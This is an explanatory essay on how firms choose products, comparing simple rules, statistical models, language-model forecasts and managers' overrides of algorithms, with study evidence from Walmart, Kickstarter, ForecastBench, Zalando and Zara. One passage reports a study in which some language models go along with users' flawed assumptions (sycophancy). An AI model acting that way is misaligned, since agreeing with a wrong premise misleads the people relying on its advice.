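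Luan and colleagues simulated 1,728 hiring situations, using typical correlations from earlier research. Regression was more accurate than the simple rule 44% of the time with samples of 30 pairs, 49% with 100 pairs and 65% with 1,000. It therefore needed more than 100 pairs to be the better method more often than not, even though the simulated data followed the kind of additive formula that suits regression. With 1,000 pairs, regression was more accurate 71% of the time when the cues were of similar value, and 59% when one cue outweighed the other two combined.

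### The survey of 122 firms

The widely repeated claim that analysis slows managers down without improving their choices comes from West, Acar and Caruana's *Choosing among alternative new product development projects* (2020). They surveyed senior managers at 122 British firms in advertising, digital media, publishing and software. Each manager recalled the latest decision about which new project to back and rated how much it had relied on data analysis, instinct and each of 11 simple rules, such as picking the option with the most points in its favour.

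Managers who combined instinct with simple rules and those who combined analysis with simple rules both scored 85 out of 100 for accuracy, but the second group reported spending more time on the decision. On this basis, Acar and West (2021) told business readers in *When an Educated Guess Beats Data Analysis* that decisions based on instinct and simple rules were "just as accurate". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Potency of Shortcuts in Decision-Making* also says simple rules choose successful projects as accurately as a comprehensive analysis.

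The survey can't support either statement, because nobody checked whether the projects succeeded. "Accuracy" was the manager's answer to the question "How confident are you that you made the right choice?" Only three of the 122 managers relied on analysis alone, too few to compare with the others. About one in five of the managers approached sent back a usable answer, and they described different kinds of project. West and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The result on time is more believable, since people can usually remember whether a decision took a long time. But the survey provides almost no evidence about which method picks better projects.

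### A rule is also an algorithm

Without the survey, the case for simple rules rests on the customer and hiring studies, and neither shows intuition doing better than a formal method. The nine-month rule and Δ-inference are formal methods that a spreadsheet can apply, like Dawes's equal-weight formulas. The research is evidence against unnecessary complexity, not for trusting hunches, and it gives a firm good reason to write its rule down and test it.

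Choosing the rule after seeing the results spoils the test. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated and worthless rules, each right half the time, on 50 past cases. There is about an 88% chance that at least one will be right at least 60% of the time. Psychologists have described many heuristics, so there is usually one that would have worked. The same problem arises when a data scientist tries 20 versions of a model and reports the best.

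### Forecasting sales at Walmart

The strongest evidence for complex models in business comes from the M5 competition of 2020, the fifth in a series that the forecaster Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. In it, 5,507 teams from 101 countries forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales, ranging from one product in one store to the company's total. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports the results.

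The most accurate simple method was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past sales and gives less weight to older ones. Only 7.5% of the teams, about 410, beat it. The winning team's error was about 22% lower than exponential smoothing's across all levels of the data, but only about 3% lower for individual products in individual stores.

We would expect the gap between those two figures from the division of error. Sales of one product in one store are mostly irreducible noise, so even an excellent model can't improve much on a simple one. When sales are added up over many products, the chance movements largely cancel, but a mistake that affects all the products, such as overlooking a holiday, doesn't. The better model may therefore be very useful to a planner who books warehouse space for a region, but it will barely help a buyer who orders for one shelf.

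*A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports that all of the 50 best methods in the M5 competition used machine learning, most prominently a technique that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the last. In the previous competition, which ended in 2018, only two sophisticated methods had beaten the simple statistical ones. The M5 teams had years of daily sales for thousands of related Walmart products, and a model could learn from all of them together. Walmart has far more data than a complex model is likely to need to beat a simple rule, while most firms have far less than that.

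The result still depends on the choice of simple method. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reran the comparison with different exponential smoothing software and a simplified version of the winning approach. Smoothing was then about half a percent more accurate and needed less computing. A small lead for either side can therefore come from how carefully someone built the other.

*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) used the forecasts of 50 M5 teams to compare averaging forecasts equally with learning how much weight to give each. It learned the weights from the first 21 days of the test period, with restraints to prevent overfitting, and checked them on the next seven. The learned weights were more accurate than equal ones whether the study combined five teams or all 50. This is a real gain for the more complex method, but it was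 measured on only one week of sales at one retailer. The study also chose its teams from the final ranking, which a firm choosing among forecasters in advance wouldn't have.

Complex methods have a harder time in financial markets. In the next competition, described in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), teams predicted how investments would perform over 12 months and chose portfolios. Of 163 teams, 38 forecast better than a very simple benchmark and 47 built better portfolios, but only 11 did both. Just three beat the benchmark's forecasts every month. Other investors react to any pattern that can be forecast, whereas a forecast doesn't change what Walmart's shoppers buy.

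### Running the comparison

Gigerenzer asks that any such test use cases the methods haven't seen and compare the methods with each other, since beating chance is too easy. The kitchen firm can do both with its existing records. It splits the year as it did for the table of good signs, builds the model and one simple rule on the first nine months, and compares both with the buyers' own ratings on the last three. It should also test the average of the model's and the rule's predictions, and a forecast that gives every launch the base rate.

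Old records cover only the proposals that the buyers funded, so the firm also needs a test on new ones. Each Monday, the firm can list the model's top ten and the rule's top ten out of the forty proposals. Suppose seven proposals usually appear on both lists. The firm funds those seven, then draws three by lot from the six that appear on only one list. In a year, this produces 156 launches chosen by lot, about 78 from each list.

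Only launches on which the model and the rule disagree can show which method is better, and there aren't many of them. If the model's disputed choices succeed 41% of the time and the rule's 31%, using the model would raise the firm's overall hit rate by three points. Even then, the rule's choices would have about an 11% chance of doing as well or better over a full year. The draw for disputed places also lowers the firm's hit rate by about 1.5 points during the test, because half of those places go to the weaker list.

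The firm should therefore decide before the test how large a lead would justify the model's price. A vendor may offer a month's trial instead, which would produce about a dozen disputed launches, roughly six from each list. At the same success rates, the rule would match or beat the model in more than 40% of such trials.

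## Asking a language model for the odds

A firm entering a new market has no records from that market to count. Suppose the kitchen firm is considering twelve pet products, including a slow-feeding bowl and a self-cleaning litter tray. Its 520 past launches contain little information about pet owners. A language model can still produce an estimate, because its training text includes reviews, launch announcements and trade articles about thousands of other firms' products. In effect, the model uses those products as a huge reference class. Nobody can list the cases, and the firm can't find out which ones shaped an estimate, so it can judge the estimates only by comparing them with actual results.

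### Putting the question

The firm can copy much of the procedure used to rank new products in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The procedure starts with a summary of about 500 words for each option, under the same headings, such as the problem, the product, its users, the risks and the team. Without this step, a model might prefer the litter tray only because its buyer wrote two enthusiastic pages and the bowl's buyer wrote three lines.

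They then asked for comparisons of two options at a time instead of a full ranking. Twelve products form 66 pairs. The firm should put each pair to the model twice, swapping the order, to cancel out any tendency to favour the product that comes first. In each of the 132 comparisons, the model writes a short analysis and then names a winner. The products are ranked by their number of wins. If the model gives one careless answer, a product loses one win out of a possible 22, whereas a careless answer to "rank these twelve" can spoil the whole list. The Monday pile of forty proposals would take 1,560 comparisons, which is practical only because software can run them.

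A ranking doesn't give the odds, because one product would come first even if all twelve were below the break-even probability. The firm also has to ask for the probability that each product will succeed, using the definition of success in its own records.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, averaged eight forecasts per question in a forecasting contest. Averaging removes only the random part of the error. A model that overrates gadgets will overrate them in all eight runs. Shared errors like this reduce what extra runs add. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are worth only about 1.1 independent ones. When Csaszar and colleagues ran four models ten times each, three became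 slightly more accurate and one became much less accurate. Paying for a better model is probably wiser than paying for many runs of a weak one.

Ambiguous instructions can also make the advice worse. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave 30 business scenarios to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as getting a launch ready "for the target", which could mean a sales figure, a date or a group of customers. When people cleared up the ambiguities first, the advice improved for strategic, tactical and operational decisions, mainly because it followed the constraints in the scenario more closely.

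The same study tested for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. When instructions rested on a flawed assumption, some models challenged it and others went along with it. An automated grader scored the advice, so the study measured how sound the advice looked, not how decisions turned out. The result is still a good reason to hide one's preferences. A manager who writes "we're excited about the litter tray, so what are its chances?" invites agreement, while asking the model to compare two neutral summaries doesn't reveal which product the manager prefers.

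### Outcomes the model may already know

Suppose the firm tests a model by describing a pet camera from 2021 and asking whether it will succeed. The model may answer correctly because its training text includes reviews of that camera, or news that its maker went bankrupt. This problem, called training-data leakage, makes a model look better at forecasting than it is. The firm would discover this only when it asked about a product that hadn't launched yet.

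Removing names helps, but a model may still recognise a case from its details. VCBench (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can pick out successful start-up founders from anonymised profiles. Csaszar and colleagues cite it among the evidence that models forecast well. But the founders had already succeeded or failed, so the results show forecasting skill only to the extent that the anonymising kept models from recognising them.

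A web search about a past event can cause the same problem by returning pages written after it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, describes a system that scored slightly better than superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) on questions that had already resolved. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also tested it on 64 questions about the future, which they said were too few to tell its accuracy apart from that of prediction markets.

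The kitchen firm's own records aren't a safe test either, since the model's training text may include online customer reviews of many of those products. The firm can test the model on launches from after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, provided the model can't search the web. Recording forecasts before the outcomes exist is safer still.

### Thirty Kickstarter projects

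Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde ran a test of that kind on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to proposed products. They took 30 American technology projects that had launched after all the models' training cutoffs and were still raising money. The summaries left out each project's name, the website and the amount raised so far. The researchers collected all forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive.

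They tested 19 language models: five versions of GPT-5, three each of Grok 4 and Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders, and each time had to choose the project that would raise more money.

The researchers put the same 870 comparisons to 346 managers recruited online. Each manager judged three pairs, and the researchers combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors also ranked all 30 projects on paper, without software, while being filmed. They were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme with experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking.

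The table compares the resulting rankings with the money each project raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means it had no relationship with the actual order. The last column shows how much an evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
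|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

According to the paper's introduction, the best person ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, but the detailed results give 67%, which fits the correlation of 0.45 better.

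The lead over the combined managers is unlikely to be due to luck (p = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain, because with only 30 projects its p-value is 0.063, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Three investors are also too few to represent the profession, and their scores ranged from useless to fairly good.

Gemini's 0.74 is probably a little too high, because the best of 19 scores usually owes something to luck. The researchers repeated the test on 26 later projects with models only, so we don't know how people would have done on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scored 0.69. The second set was harder, since nearly a third of the projects raised less than $100 and many were almost tied. Models that did well in the first round tended to do well in the second, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54.

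A model's general reputation was a poor guide to how well it would do. The two Claude models ranked near the bottom of the 19 in the first round, although they were among the strongest on most standard tests, and the smallest Gemma model beat the largest. Of three benchmarks, only Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge and reasoning, tracked accuracy, and scores on it explained about a third of the differences between models. A firm should therefore test several models on its own kind of product before choosing one.

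### Two big successes and a simple rule

The managers reached 85% in the last column despite their correlation of 0.19 because, according to Csaszar and colleagues, most of their mistakes were in ranking the mediocre projects, which hardly affects the money. The best investor ranked the projects better overall but missed some of the largest successes.

That column depends heavily on two projects. A ring for controlling a computer raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together 78% of the money that the top five raised. Anyone who put both in their top five scored at least 78%, and anyone who missed either could score at most about 66%. The column is therefore weak evidence that the managers spotted winners better than the investors did, and equally weak evidence of the models' skill. This is still the measure that matters for a firm that earns most of its profit from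 a few products, but estimating it would take many more than 30 projects.

The tournament didn't include a simple rule, but the paper lists each project's category and the amount it raised, which is enough to test one. The rule ranks every physical product above every app, website or piece of software, and orders the projects within each group at random. On the 30 projects, it gets about 69% of pairs right on average, slightly more than the best investor, with a rank correlation of about 0.54.

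The rule that the website's backers prefer gadgets to apps is suspect because it comes from looking at the results. On the 26 later projects, it gets about 67% of pairs right, with a correlation of about 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly better than that, but GPT-5 Mini, at 0.49, and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, at 0.46, were no better than the rule. Much of the gap between the models and the people could therefore come from this one preference, which an experienced seller could have known, though the best models used other information too.

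The kitchen firm's proposals are also harder to tell apart than the Kickstarter projects. It is easier to distinguish a vacuum cleaner that raised $400,000 from an app that raised $10 than to choose between two lids that might each sell a few thousand units. Csaszar and colleagues accept that Kickstarter, with its standard descriptions and quick results, may not test the kind of judgement that sceptics such as Felin and Holweg have in mind.

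### Adding a person to the model

Many firms would want to combine the model's ranking with an expert's. In the tournament, combining Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking with the best investor's lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining Gemini's with GPT-5 Mini's instead raised the correlation to 0.77, a gain small enough to be luck. No larger group, including all the models or everybody, did better than Gemini alone.

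An equal average helps when two forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, as the model and the rule did in the pan example. Here one forecaster was much better, so equal weighting pulled the combined ranking towards the weaker one. The researchers combined the rankings afterwards, so the investor never saw Gemini's analysis and couldn't point out any mistakes in it. The result therefore doesn't rule out gains from working together.

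The researchers conclude that choosing the single best model beats averaging. That advice is hard to follow because they knew which model was best only after the results came in. A combination of the top three models scored about 0.69, a small loss compared with picking the wrong model from the 19. A firm with no test results of its own could reasonably average two or three strong models.

### Against the best human forecasters

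The Kickstarter tournament tested rankings, so it doesn't show whether events that a model gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for probabilities. Its questions are about future events, so leakage can't help. It scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

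The gap between language models and the best human forecasters has narrowed quickly. In autumn 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public. By January 2026, according to Bastani and colleagues, a preview of Grok 4.20 and a system from the company Cassi AI had narrowed the gap to 0.017.

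In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's latest system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

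Critics object to ForecastBench's use of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the answer, but the figure comes from the institute's earlier work. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the prices by August, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, and neither had the superforecasters. A system that mostly copies the price will therefore look about as good as the superforecasters on these questions.

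No market sets a price on the kitchen firm's litter tray, so skill at reading prices wouldn't help the firm. This objection doesn't apply to the benchmark's other questions, which come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the evidence for AI is stronger there. The Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary ranking put 17 systems ahead of the superforecasters on these questions.

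*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a separate, more recent contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of ten, which again suggests leaving weak models out of an average.

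The chatbots managers use differ somewhat from the leading forecasting systems. Specialist companies build most of those systems, which search for recent information and combine several forecasts. Cassi's system, for instance, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches the web for each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

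Alexander also describes a weakness that matters more to a business. Most test questions are about whether something will happen. A manager needs a conditional forecast, such as what will happen if the firm launches the litter tray or cuts the price. About a year before Alexander's article of November 2026, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than the best superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

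Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because it can mix the effect of advertising with the team's reasons for spending the money, as the kitchen firm's own records do. To find the effect of the advertising, the model would have to compare cases that are alike in everything else. Some companies try this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The institute's researchers are testing the idea in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved position and replay it with one thing changed.

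### From the odds to an order

A firm with accurate odds still has to choose an action, and language models can get that choice wrong even when given the odds. The clearest test is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B over 15 rounds. Each item sells for 12 francs, unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

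The best order depends on the break-even probability. If an item costs 3 francs, ordering one more pays as long as the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or 25%. That chance falls to 25% at about 225 items. If the cost is 9 francs, the chance has to be above 75%, so the best order is 75. The table compares the average orders with those of people in an earlier experiment.

| | Item costs 3 francs | Item costs 9 francs |
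|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

Both people and models ordered too little of the cheaper, more profitable item and too much of the more expensive, less profitable one, staying close to the average demand of 150. With the cheaper item, the mistake does little harm, since an order of 182 earns on average about 4% less than the best order. With the more expensive item, the best order earns an average of about 114 francs a round and the typical human order about 46, while GPT-4's typical order loses about 84.

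The models also moved their orders towards the previous round's demand, although each round's demand was independent of the last. After its largest misses, GPT-4o did this at least 83% of the time, compared with at most 38% for people. When Liu and colleagues put the formula for the best order in the prompt, GPT-4o followed it almost exactly. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right number and then adjusted it for irrelevant risks.

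These models are old, and newer ones are much better at following a formula. The firm can still easily guard against errors in the decision step by asking the model only for the range of likely demand and calculating the order in a spreadsheet.

Models can also misjudge how much to stake. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three psychological tests to 360 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models mostly scored higher than the people. In one test, players saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour hid a coin and bet on the guess. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people typically staked about a quarter of their points, and they staked more as the odds improved. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever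 the odds.

Large stakes do best in this test because it is scored on the total. Under the Kelly rule, a firm that reinvests its capital would stake 20% of it at those odds if a win pays as much as a loss costs. A firm that staked 90% each time would typically lose about 40% of its capital per bet. The people's caution therefore looks worse in the experiment than it would in a business.

### Running a company for eleven years

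A sequence of linked decisions is harder still. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the model could try to raise money, close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, or do nothing. New money took up to six months to arrive, and the run ended if cash fell below zero.

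The researchers tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They report that 16% of runs survived all 132 months, although their survival rates for individual models average about 19%. Five models survived none of their runs. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs and did far better than a version of Qwen3.5 more than forty times its size.

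Two finance professionals survived every time, with an average final score of $152 million compared with $79 million for Qwen3.5-9B. They closed the books in 94% of months and rarely asked for money, but three quarters of their requests succeeded. They built a large reserve early, which carried them through the downturn around months 40 to 60, when most of the models ran out of cash.

The comparison may make the professionals look more skilled than they are. They had as much experience, at least 8 and 14 years, as the two experts who had checked the simulator for the researchers. If they were the same people, they already knew how the company behaved.

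The models' failures are clear even without the comparison. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. It analyzed the company at the start and kept relying on that analysis as it went out of date, until the company ran out of money. The large Qwen3.5 ran repeated forecasts but never closed the books, so it based its plans on figures it hadn't checked. It also waited too long to raise money.

Csaszar and colleagues report that Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, found that language models outperformed human decision makers in other, simplified strategy simulations. Those simulations had well-defined payoffs, whereas in the lending company simulation the model had to spend a month to find out the company's true finances. The designers of both kinds of simulation wrote the rules that decide success, so neither result carries over directly to a real market.

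Most of what the professionals did could be written as a short rule: close the books every month unless raising money, and raise money early, while conditions are good. Han and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but it might well have outlasted most of the eleven models. A firm could require an AI agent to follow one when giving it a budget.

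## Deciding who has the last word

Even a model that beats both the buyers and a simple rule will sometimes favour a product that an experienced buyer expects to flop. The buyer may then want to override the model, meaning to depart from what it recommends. A firm should settle beforehand whose view counts. It can:

1. follow the advice every time
2. let managers override it whenever they disagree
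3. let managers override it only for certain kinds of reason, which they have to state
4. treat the advice as one opinion among several, for example as one vote in a meeting

### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose an algorithm gets 70% of yes-or-no decisions right, a manager gets 60% right, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely. Only the algorithm is right in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of cases, and only the manager is right in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. They therefore disagree in 46% of cases, and the manager is right in 18/46, or 39%, of those.

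If the manager wins every disagreement, the firm's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. But the algorithm is still wrong in 39% of the disagreements, and a manager who overrode it only in those cases would raise the firm's accuracy to 88%. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding improves results only if the manager is right in more than half of the overrides.

| How the firm decides | Right decisions |
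|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm every time | 70% |
| Lets the manager win every disagreement | 60% |
| Lets the manager win a quarter of disagreements, picked at random | 67.5% |
| Lets the manager win a quarter of disagreements, and the manager is right in 60% of them | 72.3% |
| Takes a majority vote of the algorithm and two such managers | 69.6% |

The vote doesn't improve on the algorithm because when two managers agree with each other but not with the algorithm, they are right only 49% of the time. When three managers who judged separately do so, they are right 59% of the time. An equal vote gives a weaker judge too much influence. This is also why adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered its correlation to 0.67 in the Kickstarter test.

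The buyer's and the model's errors are probably not independent, since both often look at the same facts. If they are wrong together in 20% of cases instead of 12%, they disagree less often, in 30% of cases, and the buyer is right in only a third of those.

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose that half of all proposals would succeed at the smaller launch firm, whose break-even probability is 40%. A launch that the manager wants and the algorithm rejects succeeds 39% of the time, so funding it loses only about $200 on average. A launch that the algorithm favours and the manager rejects succeeds 61% of the time, so turning it down gives up about $5,200 on average. With these payoffs, the firm can let managers add launches much more freely than veto them.

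### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts with formulas, also described a strong reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula can't account for the accident because broken legs are too rare to appear in the records of his evenings.

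The broken leg is a good reason because it is a definite fact, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect on the outcome is large and obvious. The kitchen firm's equivalent would be news that the only factory making the jar opener has burned down. A buyer's feeling that the jar opener is too expensive doesn't qualify, because the price is already in the records.

Many useful facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg, and the firm can work out how strong one has to be. Suppose the model gives the tenth product on its Monday list a 36% chance of success, and a buyer wants to replace it with one the model puts at 27%. To justify the swap, the buyer's fact would have to raise the odds on the second product from 27:73 to 36:64, a factor of about 1.5. The fact therefore has to be at least one and a half times as common among successes as among failures, and it mustn't repeat something the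 model has already counted. A large retailer's promise to stock the product could easily pass this test.

Managers who may override a model when they know of an unusual fact it doesn't account for (a "broken leg") can start to see such exceptions in too many cases. Studies of real firms show how often managers think they have found one, and how those decisions turn out.

### Exceptions in hiring

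*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The typical recruit stayed only 99 days, although the first weeks were paid training. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but let recruiting managers hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

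The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among the 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, hired people who stayed about 6% less time. This held for managers at the same location who were choosing from similar applicants. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test, about 9% at one standard deviation above the average exception rate, compared with 25% at the average.

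Managers might have had good reasons for their exceptions, so the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. The exceptions also showed no sign of working faster while they stayed, although the researchers had output figures for only a quarter of the hires.

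The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and the records don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The result held, though, in applicant pools with enough green applicants to fill every post. In the study, managers who made many exceptions tended to do worse, but that doesn't imply that managers should make none. The evidence comes from routine jobs, and from recruiters who generally don't supervise the people they hire. A sales director choosing a deputy sees much more of each candidate and learns from working with the person afterwards.

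### Where merchants knew more than the algorithm

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a randomized experiment at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from each store's shelves, but its buyers had been rejecting more than half of the algorithm's choices. For 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

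The whole loss from overrides came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. For products new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). New parts have no sales history at the retailer because car dealers handle replacements while a car is under warranty. The manufacturers who supply those dealers know how the parts are selling, and buyers hear about it in conversation. This is the closest example in the field evidence of a "broken leg", a relevant fact that a person knows but the model lacks, because the buyers had specific outside information about the products with the least sales data.

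A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human involvement.

The two results may differ because the merchants could change different things. A buyer who rejects the removal of a product replaces the algorithm's whole calculation, whereas a merchant who raises a forecast adds information and leaves the calculation to the algorithm. People are poor at that calculation. In the newsvendor experiments, players who knew the odds still ordered the wrong amounts. However, the two merchant experiments covered different decisions several years apart, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

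The later experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to the Web Appendix to the study by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. The merchants' changes cut the squared error of the forecasts by about 60% for new products but made practically no difference to accuracy for established ones. About 97% of the extra profit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before, and the changes reduced profit on some products that earned little. The merchants had adjusted around 80% of the established products. A similar firm could ask its merchants to review only its top earners and newest products, and probably keep nearly all of the gain.

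### Screening the overrides

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, tried to sort good overrides from bad ones before they took effect. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can override it with a deeper discount, and do so in about 7% of cases. They follow fashion trends closely, but each discount they set applies in every country, while the algorithm can set a higher price in Sweden than in Spain.

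Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked managers' discounts by how the company's forecast profit margin at the manager's price compared with that at the algorithm's price. In a first experiment, they blocked a random selection of discounts from the lower half of this ranking, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. Profit probably rose by so much because these products had been earning almost nothing at the managers' prices.

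That experiment covered only the overrides that looked bad in advance. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but overall profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half seemed to increase it. The estimate of that increase was too uncertain to rule out chance.

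Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, and two weeks is too short to show what happened to the clothes left unsold at the higher prices. Still, the company could use forecasts it already had to predict which overrides would do harm, so this kind of screening takes little extra work.

However, screening has a serious weakness, because it judges overrides by the algorithm's own demand forecast. If the factory burns down, the model will still predict a healthy profit on the jar opener, and the buyer's decision to drop it will look like a terrible mistake. A firm that uses screening needs an exception for definite facts that the model doesn't have.

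Another approach is to build the managers' knowledge into the algorithm. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer fitted a pricing model to the past decisions of a wholesaler's own salespeople, so the model applied their expertise consistently. Over eight business days, they randomly chose which of about 2,000 price requests came with the model's recommendation. Huelden and colleagues report that the recommendations raised profit. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer would ideally make the automated price the default and leave extreme cases to the salespeople.

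### When managers want something else

Managers sometimes override a system's advice without having extra information. The fashion chain Zara built a system to recommend price cuts during its end-of-season sales, and a pilot in two countries in 2008 raised sale revenue by 5.8%. Zara then offered the system to all its country managers and let them set the final prices. Their pay depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow its recommendations.

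In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that during Zara's winter sale of 2010, managers followed the pricing system's recommendations in 61% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4% of cases in franchise countries. When managers didn't follow the system, they often cut prices it had recommended leaving unchanged.

Zara managers were still using their old rule of cutting the price of anything that looked likely to be left over when the sale ended. The system recommended prices to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. The longer a product's stock would last at its current rate of sale, the more often managers overrode the recommendation. Managers of Zara's own stores also overrode it more when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they fell back on the rule to save effort. Franchise managers tended to override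 it slightly less when they had more prices to set.

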